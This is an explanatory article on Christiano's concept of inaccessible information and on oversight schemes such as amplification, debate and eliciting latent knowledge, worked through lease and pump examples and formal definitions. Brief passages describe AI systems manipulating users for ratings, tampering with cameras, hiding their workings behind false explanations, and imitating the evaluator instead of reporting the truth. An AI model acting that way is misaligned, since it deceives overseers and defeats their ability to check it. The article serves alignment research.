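# Accessible and Inaccessible Information in Trained Models

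## Trained models, overseers and amplification

In AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people want, *inaccessible information* is information that a machine-learning model uses but that people can neither check nor obtain as a by-product of training the model on things they can check. Any other information the model uses is *accessible*. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano introduced the two terms in June 2020, partly to describe a limit of amplification and debate, two schemes he had helped to invent. Both schemes aim to let people supervise models more capable than themselves and to extract what those models have learned in training.

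### What training leaves in a model

A machine-learning model is a function with a great many adjustable numbers, called weights. Suppose a firm trains one on old shop leases. Each example pairs the paperwork that existed on the day of signing (the lease, the letters, the landlord's public accounts) with a later finding about whether landlord and tenant ended up in court within three years. The model outputs a probability, and a formula called the loss turns that probability into a penalty. A common choice is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. The penalty is 0.11 when *p* is 0.9, 0.69 when *p* is 0.5, and 2.30 when *p* is 0.1. Training repeatedly nudges every weight in whichever direction lowers the average penalty, often millions of times.

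All this needs known answers, and OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) starts from the problem of supplying them. Sometimes an algorithm can do it, for example by counting the score in a game of Go. Often a person labels examples or judges what the model produced. But nobody can reliably judge the design of a transit system, or every detail of the security of a large computer network. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) points out that if we waited to see how the transit system turned out, each data point would arrive ten years late. Training on a stand-in such as reported user satisfaction could produce a system that gets high ratings by manipulating the users. A model's *overseer* is whoever or whatever judges its outputs, during training or afterwards. Much of the difficulty in what follows comes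 from overseers who know less than the model they judge.

Nothing in the lease model's training mentions the landlord's finances. But suppose that landlords who are running out of money tend to demand large deposits, hurry the signing and file their accounts late, and then tend to end up in court. "This landlord is running out of money" is a *latent variable*, a fact about the world that one has to infer because nobody observes it directly. A network can treat the deposit, the hurry and the late accounts as unrelated hints, or its weights can come to combine them into one internal quantity that represents the landlord's solvency and use that quantity wherever it helps. Combining the hints will often predict better on leases that show them in unfamiliar combinations. Where it lowers the loss, training moves the weights towards it, even though the data contains no "insolvent" label. *Introduction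 to inaccessible information*, a primer on Christiano's idea, describes the same process in a model of a person, where training on what Alice will say next may produce a model of Alice's thoughts.

*Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* gives a cleaner example, set in a world that has machine learning but no Newtonian mechanics. People there record the positions of the planets for a few hundred days, train a neural network on the data and get highly accurate forecasts many days ahead. Something in the network plays the role that masses and orbits play in a physics textbook, but it may not be equivalent to Newton's laws. Ancient astronomers predicted the planets' positions fairly well using circles that moved along other circles, so accurate predictions don't by themselves show which latent variables a model uses.

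In an interview with Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP, Christiano said that a system correctly believes X to the extent that some representation inside it correlates with whether X is true. He treats this condition as subjective, so observers with different background knowledge can apply it differently. In this sense, the lease model knows that the landlord is going broke to the extent that something inside it correlates with the landlord's solvency. Correlation alone is a weak requirement, since the mercury in a thermometer correlates with the temperature. A sensible further requirement is that the model's outputs depend on the representation, so that changing the solvency quantity changes the court forecast. Saying that the model "knows" something in this sense doesn't imply that it understands or experiences anything, or that its beliefs are neatly organized. Christiano told Filan that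 he pictures a network in which many scattered parts could each be considered a belief about something.

It also doesn't imply that the model can output the information it contains. The lease model outputs only the probability of a court case. It may contain a good estimate of the landlord's solvency but have no way to output it.

### Amplification and distillation

Suppose a shopkeeper wants an AI system to answer a harder question, whether a sixty-page lease is safe to sign. No archive holds the answer, and she isn't a lawyer, so she can't judge the system's "yes" or "no" by reading the lease herself. *Amplification* makes her a better judge by giving her helpers. Christiano and colleagues write H for the human, X for the model in training, and Amplify<sup>H</sup>(X) for the human working with several copies of X.

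1. The shopkeeper takes the question Q and asks a copy of X something smaller, such as which clauses let the landlord end the lease early.
2. The copy answers. She asks another copy what she would owe in that event, and a third whether anything in the schedules contradicts clause 14. Each copy deals only with its own question.
3. She reads the subanswers, decides how much each one matters, and writes down her answer A to the original question.
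4. The engineers store the pair (Q, A) and train X, by ordinary supervised learning, to produce A directly from Q.

The fourth step is *distillation*, which trains one fast model to imitate the slow team of a human and her helpers. The improved X then supplies the helpers for the next round. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) summarizes the scheme as repeatedly training a model M to imitate Amp(M), a human who answers questions with access to M. In the overview's version, Amp(M) also inspects M every time the target of imitation changes.

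At first X answers at random and is no help. The shopkeeper can still answer the smallest questions unaided, such as whether clause 9 names a date, and X learns to copy her answers. With X's help she can then answer slightly larger questions, X learns those too, and so on. At every stage the team is modestly better than a single copy of X, so X can always learn from it. Christiano and colleagues stress that even if ten copies working together do only 10 percent better than one, the training signal is still useful, however wasteful the arrangement. To save the human's time, they also train a second model to predict which subquestions she would ask and how she would combine the replies, and this model generates most of the training data.

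OpenAI says amplification requires a person who can break a piece of the task into clear smaller components and can do the smallest instances alone, such as judging whether one line of a log file looks suspicious. The shopkeeper doesn't need to take in all sixty pages but does need to know what to ask about them.

In 2018, Christiano and colleagues ran small experiments on five algorithmic puzzles, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64. X learned them nearly as fast as a model trained on the true answers, using about twice the computation per question. Training used the rule for splitting questions between 6,000 and 24,000 times per puzzle, whereas ordinary training required tens of millions of labelled examples. But the "human" was a hand-written program, and the researchers concede that the results don't show whether people can split up interesting real tasks.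 The program could also look up everything the final answer depended on, by asking a few basic questions about the puzzle, such as whether one point linked to another, and immediately getting correct answers. So none of the puzzles required inaccessible information like the lease model's hunches about landlords, which are built up from long experience.

Christiano calls the ideal that amplification approximates *HCH*, which stands, recursively, for "Humans Consulting HCH". In the shopkeeper's case, she is at the top of a tree, and each question she asks goes to another copy of her, who has the same time to think and can put questions to further copies in the same way. The copy who gets "is clause 14 enforceable?" might ask what the clause says, what the local law on rent rises is, and whether the two conflict. Answers then go back up the tree. This helps only if the questions get simpler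 on the way down, because if every copy passed the question on unchanged, nobody would ever answer it. A tree ten levels deep in which everyone asks ten questions contains 1,111,111,111 people, so nobody proposes to build one. The hope is that a model distilled over many rounds ends up answering roughly as the tree would. People disagree about how much such a tree could work out, and the disagreement becomes important once the model has learned things from data that nobody in the tree has seen.

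### Debate

In *debate*, the overseer listens to opposing models instead of directing assistants. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) defines it as a zero-sum game. Two models see a question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements, then a human judge reads the exchange and picks the winner.

In the lease example, debater A answers that the lease is safe to sign, and debater B answers that it isn't. B points to clause 14, which lets the landlord raise the rent at will. A replies that schedule 2 caps any rise at 3 percent a year. B quotes the line under which the cap lapses after the second year. A has no reply, and the shopkeeper, who has looked at three sentences out of sixty pages, rules for B. Training then adjusts the weights to make moves like B's more likely and moves like A's less likely. After training, the shopkeeper can skip the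 debate and take the opening answer.

Three sentences can stand in for sixty pages because the debate follows a single path through the tree of possible arguments. If A had a better defence than schedule 2, A would have used it, so A's defeat on this path is evidence that A would have lost on the others too. Irving and colleagues show how far this can go with a puzzle about counting primes, and the same method works for the lease. Say there are 1,024 separate charges and A misstates the total. B objects, A has to give a subtotal for each half, and B picks the half that is wrong. After ten rounds of halving they disagree about one charge, which the shopkeeper looks up. In complexity theory, a judge limited to quick computations who checks a single model's answer can settle the problems in the class NP. With perfect players and a debate of reasonable length, the same judge can settle everything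 in PSPACE, a class that computer scientists believe to be far larger. Irving and colleagues present this only as an analogy.

The proposal in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018) depends on its central claim, that in the debate game it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. The paper treats this as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings and fail in others. Its own evidence was one toy experiment, in which two programs argued over a handwritten digit before an automated judge that saw only a few pixels. With six pixels, debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 percent. The theory is also unfinished. *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (2026) criticises the original proposal for introducing the game without analysing it, and tries to work out how superintelligent players would behave in it.

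### The hope and its assumption

Amplification and debate both rest on the hope that a weak judge with enough of the right help can supervise a much stronger model. In the interview with Filan, Christiano explained why this might work even for a model with beliefs of its own. A system might start with some facts, apply rules to derive new ones, and choose an action based on them. A person could not evaluate the thousandth fact without the earlier ones, but a person who already has the first 999 can probably evaluate one more, and so can follow the derivation step by step and reward the system for reporting it accurately. The system could then tell people anything it could work out in order to act.

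This assumes that the helpers can together reconstruct whatever the model knows. That seems reasonable for the rent clause, since the decisive line is on the page and someone only has to find it. Irving and colleagues themselves illustrate the limit with a coin toss. Two debaters can't usefully argue over whether the coin landed heads if nobody ever reveals the result.

The landlord's solvency may be more like the coin. Suppose the forecasting model from earlier, trained on the outcomes of thousands of leases, gives this one an 80 percent chance of ending in court. The shopkeeper's helpers read every clause and find nothing wrong. The forecast rests on a pattern spread across the model's weights, which training produced because it predicted well, and there may be no chain of small, checkable steps that leads to it. The shopkeeper and her helpers would then agree that the lease is safe, while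 the model she is supposed to supervise has better information than the whole team. Amplification and debate can handle knowledge that people could assemble from pieces they are able to judge, but it is unclear whether they can handle knowledge that can't be broken down this way.

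## Information that can be checked, and information that cannot

The lease model may use the landlord's solvency without being able to output it. *Inaccessible Information* (Christiano, 2020) makes the same point about a model that predicts what Alice will say next and may represent her thoughts to do so. An overseer can train this model by comparing its predictions with what Alice says. But its training doesn't require it to answer "What is Alice thinking?", and nobody could check its answer if it gave one. The overseer can get at the model's knowledge of her thoughts only indirectly, for instance by asking what Alice would say under different conditions.

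Christiano's definition gives information two ways to count as accessible.

1. **Direct checking.** X is accessible if the overseer can check X, given other accessible information.
2. **Transfer.** Y is accessible if the simplest model that provides some accessible information X also provides Y.

Accessible information is the smallest set closed under these two rules. One can build this set by starting with nothing and applying the rules repeatedly until they add nothing new. All other information is inaccessible.

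The word "smallest" matters because larger sets can also obey the rules. Suppose an engineer could check the length of a crack if she knew the stress in the metal, and could check the stress if she knew the length of the crack, but has no other way to find out either. A set containing both facts obeys the rules, because she can use each fact to check the other. The set of all facts obeys them too. The smallest set contains neither fact, because someone who starts from nothing can't reach them.

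As an example of transfer, Christiano describes a model trained to predict the next minute, hour or day that might also correctly predict the next month or year. If the simplest way to predict tomorrow were an accurate physical simulation, the overseer could run the simulation for longer. He thinks this kind of transfer is unreliable, and he doesn't know whether long-term predictions are accessible.

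He illustrates the boundary with ten pairs of questions, mostly without explaining them, so the reasons in the table are inferences from his definition.

| Accessible | Inaccessible | Why the overseer can't check the second |
|---|---|---|
| What will Alice say? | What is Alice thinking? | Others observe only her words and behaviour |
| What's on my financial statement? | How much money do I really have? | The statement may be wrong, and the real answer depends on who controls the account |
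| Am I coughing? | What's happening with my immune system? | Symptoms reveal little of it, and the same cough can have many causes |
| How will senators vote? | What alliances and agreements exist in the senate? | Senators make many agreements in private, and some never affect a vote |
| What do I see on my computer screen? | Is my computer compromised? | An intruder may control what the screen shows |
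| What's the market price of this company? | How valuable is its intellectual property really? | Buyers price the whole company, and they may be wrong |
| Will the machine break tomorrow? | Is there hard-to-observe damage in this component? | Damage may exist for a long time without causing a failure |
| What does the news show me from 5,000 miles away? | What's actually happening there? | Only reports arrive |
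| Is this argument convincing? | Is this argument correct? | A judge can be convinced by a bad argument |
| What will happen tomorrow? | What will happen in a year? | The answer arrives after training ends, so only transfer could supply it |

In several rows, someone could falsify the first item without changing the second. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) built a research problem around this possibility in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. They imagine a system that chooses actions by predicting what cameras will show. Some actions would tamper with the cameras so that they show happy people whatever is happening, and the prediction model may contain the information that the pictures are false.

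### A machine with a hidden crack

The pair about the machine is the easiest to illustrate with numbers, all invented here. A factory runs 400 pumps in closed housings. Sensors record each pump's vibration, temperature and power use, and a model trained on years of these readings forecasts the chance that a pump will break down the next day. Assume that one quantity inside the model tracks the length of a crack in the pump's shaft and that the forecast depends on it. The model outputs only the forecast, such as a 6 percent chance that pump 212 will break down tomorrow.

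If a technician can open a pump in twenty minutes and put it back into service, the length of the crack in its shaft is accessible by direct checking. The engineers measure all 400 shafts and train the model on the crack lengths, just as they trained it on breakdowns. These measurements also make other facts accessible, such as whether one supplier's shafts crack sooner than another's.

Now suppose that opening a pump destroys it, and the factory can spare 12. The engineers have the model output a crack length for every pump and only then pick 12 at random to open. If the model is badly wrong about 40 of the 400, the chance that they open at least one of those is about 72 percent. If it is badly wrong about 8, the chance is about 22 percent.

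For simplicity, Christiano asks only whether the overseer can test something even once during training. The engineers have checked the cracks in 12 pumps, so crack lengths are accessible by that standard. But the factory needs to know about the 388 pumps that are still running, which nobody has checked. Christiano's wording leaves open whether "how long is the crack in this pump?" is one kind of question, tested 12 times, or a separate question for each pump. On the second reading, the engineers are relying on transfer from the 12 checked answers to the other 388. The choice of reading determines how much confidence the label "accessible" justifies.

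Finally, suppose the pumps are in a radioactive part of the plant that nobody can enter, even after a breakdown. The engineers can still check sensor readings and tomorrow's breakdowns. If the simplest model that forecasts tomorrow's breakdowns also forecasts the next 30 days correctly, the 30-day forecasts become accessible by transfer. The engineers can then use them to check whether a proposed order of spare pumps is large enough. The rules add nothing about cracks, so the crack length stays inaccessible even though the model computes it for every forecast.

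The engineers could check a claimed crack length if they had a little theory. Suppose they had already established that a shaft fails when its crack reaches 20 mm and that cracks grow by half a millimetre a day. A forecast that the pump will fail in 24 days would then imply a crack of 8 mm, which they could compare with the claimed length. This only works if the crack will cause the failure, though, and a worn bearing could lead to the same forecast.

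### The last mile

In the radioactive plant, the model has done nearly all the work of finding the crack but lacks the step that turns the internal quantity into an output such as "8 mm". Christiano calls this step the "last mile", and he expects the situation to be common. A good working model of Alice's thoughts might be the simplest way to predict her behaviour, but he thinks it is unlikely to describe her thoughts in understandable terms unless it also has machinery for doing so.

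This follows from the rule about the simplest model. Adding a part that outputs crack lengths makes the pump model more complex without changing its answers to any checkable question, so the original is still the simplest model that gives those answers. Crack length therefore doesn't become accessible by transfer, however small the added part is. For the pumps, that part might be a single multiplication that converts an internal value of 0.4 into 8 mm, but for Alice it might be huge, since her thoughts could be spread over thousands of internal quantities that don't line up with English sentences. Both are equally inaccessible under the definition, but they are very different in practice, because an engineer who had located the pump model's crack quantity could rank the pumps by crack length even without the conversion into millimetres.

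Christiano worries less about scientific theories than about intuitions because theories are usually extremely simple, even when their only support is a record of good predictions. Someone's sense that some code will be hard to maintain, or that one tower of cards is steadier than another, rests on a large, complicated set of habits built up over years, and the person may have little to offer in its defence beyond having usually been right.

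Some evidence suggests that models contain knowledge before they can reliably express it. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) draws this conclusion from earlier work, including findings that language models can often estimate whether their own answers are correct, and that directions in a model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing an input) track whether statements are true. But researchers can only establish this by comparing the model's internal signals with answers they already have, so the evidence is limited to knowledge that people could check anyway. The same gap between what models know and what they can express probably exists for facts nobody can check, but this kind of experiment can't confirm it.

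### Unknown, withheld and unreadable

A model that never mentions a crack may not represent one. If a tiny flaw in a pump's paint affects neither the sensors nor the breakdowns, the training described above does not push the model to represent it, and no method of questioning will reveal it. Inaccessible information, by contrast, is already in the model and affects its outputs.

A model may also give a wrong answer when it is able to output the correct one. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) tries to distinguish these cases from those in which the model does not know the answer. The paper adapts the Concealed Information Test, a lie-detection method that compares a person's reactions to the true detail with their reactions to plausible alternatives, and applies it to a model's activations. It reports that the test can distinguish hidden knowledge from ignorance in models not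 trained to evade it.

Information that a model withholds can still be accessible in Christiano's sense. If the model falsely reports no crack and a technician can open the pump in twenty minutes, the engineers will catch the error and training will penalise it. Information can also be inaccessible without being concealed. The original pump model can't lie about cracks because it has no output for them. But *Introduction to inaccessible information* lists deception as one way that information becomes inaccessible. A model whose goals conflict with its training objective might obscure its internal workings and give convincing false explanations, in which case the overseer can't find out whether it is deceptive.

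A model's forecasts can be accessible even if its weights are unreadable. Nobody can tell from the pump model's weights why it gives pump 212 a 6 percent chance of failing, but the engineers can check the forecast by waiting a day and seeing how often such forecasts come true. The primer links accessibility more closely to transparency. It roughly defines inaccessible information as anything a model knows that an outside agent can't reliably learn, and says more transparent models should contain less of it.

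The engineers might search the model's activations for the crack with a probe, a small program trained to read one property from them, and find nothing. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) argues that finding nothing proves the information is absent only if the probe loses nothing of the representation it reads, and then only for that representation. A probe that treats two different internal states as the same can miss the crack however well the engineers train it. So after a failed search, the model may lack the information, or the engineers may have used the wrong tool.

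"Accessible" also has a narrower use in research on language models. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) calls knowledge behaviourally accessible if at least one rewording of a question produces the correct answer, without hints or changes to the weights. Models answer some questions wrongly at first but correctly when they are reworded, and answer others wrongly in every wording. The test requires knowing the correct answer, so it can't be applied to Alice's thoughts or to the sealed pumps. It measures whether a model that can already state a fact does so reliably.

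### Weak points in the definition

Christiano calls his definition informal and says he ignores many nuances. One is that checking comes in degrees, as the factory with 12 pumps to spare shows. The line is even harder to draw because it depends on how long training lasts. A forecast for next year can be checked during a thirteen-month training run but not during a three-month one.

"Simplest model" has no fixed meaning either. The simplest model might be the one with the shortest description, the fewest weights or the least computation, and these could be three different models. It also depends on what the model has to provide. If it only needs to give the temperature of pump 212 one minute from now, repeating the last reading may be good enough, and that rule contains nothing about cracks. A model that has to provide every accessible fact about the factory would have to contain much more.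 Ordinary training adjusts the weights of whatever network the engineers chose until the loss is low, without searching for the simplest model in any of these senses.

One reader of the post objected that the simplest model might give false or misleading answers to questions nobody can check, perhaps because it outputs whatever its trainers would like to hear. Christiano replied that only correct transfer counts. The weight of Neptune is accessible if a model's answers give real evidence about it, not merely if the model answers "100 kg" when asked. The reader responded that an overseer who can't tell correct transfer from incorrect transfer has no good reason to trust either. This seems right, and it means that a fact can be accessible under the definition without anyone being able to know that it is.

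Some counterfactual claims can't be checked with any amount of resources, because they concern conditions the overseer can't create. When the overseer can create the conditions, they can use randomised experiments to check, at least probabilistically, claims about what Alice would do. For example, the engineers can run 200 randomly chosen pumps at half speed next winter and compare the results with the model's forecasts. But they can't find out by experiment whether pump 31, which failed last winter, would have survived at half speed.

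The boundary between accessible and inaccessible information can also change. If someone invents a remote-controlled ultrasound gauge that measures cracks through a closed housing, the crack lengths in the radioactive plant become accessible, even though the model is the same. So whether a fact is accessible depends on who is trying to check it and what instruments they have.

Some of the inaccessible items may not be facts at all. Another reader distinguished information that is hard to get from questions that have no unique answer, and suspected that "What is Alice thinking?" might be such a question. There may also be no unique answer to what a company's intellectual property is really worth. A crack is a cleaner example, partly because it has a length in millimetres.

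Christiano's pairs also leave out facts that people have no words for. The primer describes a hypothetical patient, Alice, whose cough comes from exotic nanobots, which her doctors have no concept of. A model that has to answer in the doctors' terms might report only "Alice is sick". A commenter on the primer said that examples of inaccessible information feel like cheating because naming the missing fact assumes that it already fits human concepts.

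### Two other ways to draw the line

Rohin Shah slightly changed the definition when he summarised Christiano's post in his Alignment Newsletter. He counts information as accessible if people can check it directly or if a machine-learning model "would successfully transfer" to provide it after training on other accessible information. This definition does not use the undefined notion of simplicity and depends instead on what real training produces. For the 388 unopened pumps, the test is whether a model trained on 12 measured shafts predicts the others correctly. The result could depend on the network, the data and luck, so the same fact might be accessible to one factory and inaccessible to another. Shah found the idea "deceptively hard to reason about". He often thinks of alignment as approximating what a person would say after thinking for a long time, which assumes that human reasoning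 transfers well when it runs for much longer than usual.

A later review of the post defines information as accessible when there is a straightforward way to set up training that rewards the AI for reliably and accurately communicating it. Suppose somebody found a way to reward accurate reports about the sealed pumps without opening any, for instance by exploiting consistency between reports. The crack lengths would then be accessible by the review's definition. Under Christiano's definition, they would still be inaccessible as long as nobody could check them and the simplest model didn't output them. He would say that somebody had managed to elicit inaccessible information. He warns that the name is suggestive and that readers shouldn't yet be convinced that such information can't be obtained.

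The reviewer's version is closer to what an overseer cares about. Its weakness is the word "straightforward", because people often disagree about whether a training method rewards accuracy or only the appearance of accuracy. More formal definitions try to avoid both "straightforward" and "simplest".

### Planets without Newton

Alex Flint's *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* illustrates the source of the dispute with a society that has machine learning but no Newtonian mechanics. The society's network predicts the motion of the planets well, and people want to know why the planets move as they do. They could train the network to output a description in words along with each forecast. But they have no physics textbook to check the description against, so they can only score how accurate the forecasts are and whether the description is short and sounds plausible. A false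 description that is short and sounds plausible would score as well as the true one.

Flint presumed that the network would in some sense have discovered Newton's mechanics, as the most compact way to predict the planets. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tried something close to this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* They used Newton's laws to simulate planets orbiting suns, then trained a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) to predict the planets' positions. It forecast orbits accurately even in solar systems it hadn't seen. They then trained it further on a small set of examples that gave the true gravitational force at each point. Its force predictions for other points were poor and implied a nonsensical law of gravitation that changed depending on which part of the data the researchers used.

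Vafa and colleagues gave the network correct answers about the hidden quantity, which Flint's society lacks, but it still didn't produce the law. The network seems to have predicted the orbits with separate rules of thumb, so there may have been no single law in it to report.

That result depended on how the researchers built the network. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure to the way the original network received its data. It divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and had to learn which bins were neighbours. It learned this only roughly, and without accurate distances it couldn't work out a force that depends on distance. Liu and colleagues gave their networks continuous coordinates and added noise in training, which made the forecasts more stable. When they varied how much of the past a network could use, one with a long history fitted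 ellipses to the orbit, much as Kepler had, while one limited to the immediate past came to represent forces.

So networks that all predict orbits can differ in what they have learned about gravity, and checking their forecasts may not reveal which network has learned what. The short memory that produced forces also fits what physicists already know about Newton's mechanics, where the next position depends only on the last two when the time steps are short. Flint's society might have tried a short memory by chance, but would have had no special reason to prefer the result.

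Flint used his example to argue more broadly that scores alone can't establish whether a description is honest. Machine learning searches a large space of possible programs for one whose outputs score well. He compared this with a chopstick factory in which one department makes sticks of every shape and another sends back only a score. He concluded that people need to look inside the model and build more of it by design, as engineers do with aeroplanes and microwaves. Christiano agreed that design has worked well elsewhere but said that search was badly outperforming it in AI. His main reason for hope was that AI systems may eventually do the designing.

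Commenters on the *Reply* doubted that design would remove the problem even if it worked. Someone could write a learning algorithm by hand and understand every line of it, but once the system had read a book, it would contain things that nobody had put there, and its designers would again have to ask what it had learned.

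## Formal definitions compared

Christiano never says what makes one model simpler than another, so his definition doesn't always determine whether a fact about the pumps is accessible. Four frameworks with explicit formulas overlap with much of his definition, but none matches his distinction exactly, because two are older than his 2020 post and two address related problems.

### What the developers observe

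*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) uses causal influence diagrams, which are sets of variables joined by arrows. An arrow means that one variable directly affects another. Some variables are facts about the world, some are decisions, and some are scores that a decision-maker tries to maximise. An arrow from a variable to a decision means that the decision-maker sees the variable before deciding.

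For the pumps, let Y be the crack length, S the sensor readings, Q the engineers' question, D the model's answer and U the training score. The crack affects the readings, so an arrow runs from Y to S. The model sees the readings and the question, so arrows run from S and Q to D. At the decision D,

observable variables = Pa(D); latent variables = all the others,

where Pa(D), the "parents" of D, are the variables with an arrow into D.

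By this definition, the crack is latent even for the pump model, which has no crack sensor and must infer the crack's length from S. Oversight, however, depends on what the engineers can see. Friedl and colleagues therefore take "latent" to mean latent for whoever asks the questions. The 2021 report *Eliciting latent knowledge* left this point implicit.

A variable can be latent at one decision and observable at another. Astronomers inferred Neptune's position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, but the planet stayed latent until Johann Galle saw it through a telescope in September 1846. In the diagram, the telescope adds an arrow into Galle's decision. An ultrasound gauge would do the same for the engineers. When the factory can spare 12 pumps, each pump needs its own crack variable. The variables for those 12 are observable when the engineers mark the answers, and the variables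 for the other 388 are latent.

Friedl and colleagues define a training strategy so that the training score, U, can depend only on variables the developers observe. In the radioactive plant nobody could apply the rule "one point if D equals Y", so the diagram has no arrow from Y to U. The crack can still affect the score indirectly, because the engineers can reward answers that match their own best guess from the readings. But when that guess is wrong, the score still rewards matching it. A model that learns to output the evaluator's best guess is an evaluation simulator, and the paper's impossibility theorems concern the risk of training one by accident.

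The framework also defines an honest answer. The answer y is honest if, for every other possible value y′,

Pr<sub>A</sub>(Y = y | Pa(D)) ≥ Pr<sub>A</sub>(Y = y′ | Pa(D)),

where Pr<sub>A</sub> is the probability according to the model's own picture of the world. In words, the model gives the value it considers most likely, which may be false. This can hide a lot. Suppose the model gives 40 percent to no crack in pump 212 and 20 percent each to cracks of 6, 8 and 10 mm. Its honest answer is "no crack", although it puts the chance of a crack at 60 percent. Friedl and colleagues acknowledge that a question could instead ask for probabilities or an average, and that the definition of honesty would then have to change.

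"Latent" is a broader term than "inaccessible." If the engineers can use their theory of crack growth to check a crack length against a failure forecast, the length is accessible in Christiano's sense. It is still latent in the diagram, because nobody observes it directly.

### What a limited observer can extract

An agent can observe a variable without being able to use it. Friedl and colleagues describe a drone that streams a cloud of points from a laser scanner to both a person and an AI system. The person can't interpret the points, but the AI system may use them to estimate the shapes of nearby objects well. Their formalism can't express this difference because they assume that every agent makes the best possible use of its model of the world.

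Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, measure it. They represent an observer by a set V of allowed prediction rules. Each rule f takes an input x, or no input (written ∅), and returns a probability for each possible value of Y. The penalty is the −log loss that trained the lease model. H<sub>V</sub>(Y | X) is the lowest average penalty that any rule in V achieves when it sees X, and H<sub>V</sub>(Y | ∅) is the lowest without X. The *usable information* from X to Y is the improvement:

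I<sub>V</sub>(X → Y) = H<sub>V</sub>(Y | ∅) − H<sub>V</sub>(Y | X).

V must also include rules that ignore the input, so that seeing X never makes the observer worse off on average. If V contains every possible rule, the formula gives Shannon's mutual information, the standard measure of how much one variable reveals about another.

Suppose half the pumps vibrate heavily and half run hot, independently of each other, and a pump's shaft has a deep crack exactly when one of the two readings is high and the other is normal. Half the shafts then have deep cracks, so the uncertainty without any readings is one bit. Combining the readings removes all of it, so the Shannon information is 1 − 0 = 1 bit. Now suppose a technician's rules may use only one reading. Half the pumps that vibrate heavily have deep cracks, and so do half of those that don't. Temperature alone is just as useless. The technician's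 best rule is still to predict a 50 percent chance of a crack, so the penalty is still one bit and the usable information is 1 − 1 = 0.

If an electrician wires up a lamp that lights when the two readings disagree, the technician can be right every time by looking at it. The lamp adds no new measurement, but it raises usable information from zero to one bit. Shannon information can't increase this way, because processing data never adds information about anything else. Xu and colleagues make the same point with encryption. An encrypted message reveals as much as the plain text to a reader with unlimited computation, but a reader with limited computation and no key learns almost nothing until someone decrypts it.

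Like the lamp, the crack quantity inside the pump model adds no Shannon information about a crack beyond what the readings contain, because with fixed weights everything inside the model is a function of the readings. It can still help engineers who couldn't have done the calculation themselves. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) measures this kind of gain with conditional usable information, the information an observer can use from a representation beyond what another variable already provides. The paper also warns that a representation can have high total information about Y but low usable information if it encodes Y in a tangled way. *Exploiting Contextual Knowledge in LLMs through V-usable Information based Layer Enhancement* (2025) measures usable information in each layer of a language model to track how easily a family of simple predictors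 can recover the right answer from the internal state.

An average over all pumps may give little information about pump 212. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) uses a single-case version, which compares the penalty for one outcome with and without the input. If the readings raise the estimated chance of a deep crack from 10 to 40 percent and the shaft does have one, they contributed log₂(0.4/0.1) = 2 bits. If the shaft is sound, they contributed log₂(0.6/0.9), or about −0.6 bits, because the observer would have predicted better without them.

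All of these measures require someone to choose Y in advance. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) proposes one that doesn't. *Epiplexity* is the amount of structure, as opposed to unpredictable noise, that an observer with limited computing power can extract from data. A rough measure of it is the area between a model's training-loss curve and its final loss. The paper motivates the idea with AlphaZero, which learned superhuman play from only the rules of its games. Because the rules and the training method are short to write down, Shannon's theory implies that AlphaZero learned almost nothing. Epiplexity could show that the pump model had learned a great deal from its readings, but not whether any of it concerned cracks. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026) makes a related point about physics, where running a simulation can turn structure that was only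 implicit in a theory into something researchers can use.

For oversight, the main weakness of usable information is that it is hard to measure. Xu and colleagues prove an upper limit on the error of an estimate made from samples. For a yes-or-no question about deep cracks, with 12 opened pumps and 90 percent confidence, that limit is at least 1.4 bits, which guarantees nothing because the answer contains at most one bit. With 1,200 pumps, the limit is at least 0.14 bits. In the radioactive plant, the usable information still has a definite value, but nobody can estimate it this way without known crack lengths. There is also no obvious way to write down the set V for a human engineer with a notebook, colleagues and a month to think.

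### Whose beliefs to trust

In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano (2019) tries to define when an overseer A is better informed than a computation C, such as a trained network. He avoids the need for known answers by comparing A and C from the standpoint of a third reasoner. He finds A's beliefs by asking A questions. C may not answer questions, so he allows any reasonable way of *ascribing* beliefs to it from its behaviour or structure. One could take its outputs at face value, ask which beliefs would explain its choices if it were pursuing some goal, or ask what it would have output if the facts had been different.

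For the pump model, one method reads off the 6 percent forecast, and another finds the internal quantity that tracks the crack and converts it into 8 mm. A method is unreasonable if the difficult computation happens in the ascription itself. Someone who copied the raw readings out of the model's memory, simulated the shaft separately and called the result the model's belief would be describing their own calculation. Christiano says he has no precise test for this and calls it the biggest source of informality in his definition.

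The comparison itself is exact. Let E₁ and E₂ be two sets of beliefs, so that E₁[X] is the first reasoner's estimate of a quantity X. Let E, without a number, be the beliefs of the person judging them. Then E₁ *epistemically dominates* E₂, from the judge's point of view, if

E[X | Φ(E₁, E₂)] = E[E₁[X] | Φ(E₁, E₂)]

for every bounded quantity X and every "nice" property Φ. Here Φ is a piece of information about the two sets of beliefs, such as "the first estimate is about 3 mm and the second about 8 mm". The bar means "after learning that". So the left side is what the judge expects X to be after learning Φ, and the right side is what the judge expects the first reasoner's estimate to be after learning the same thing. "Nice" means simple to state and, roughly, dependent on only finitely many estimates, each within some margin.

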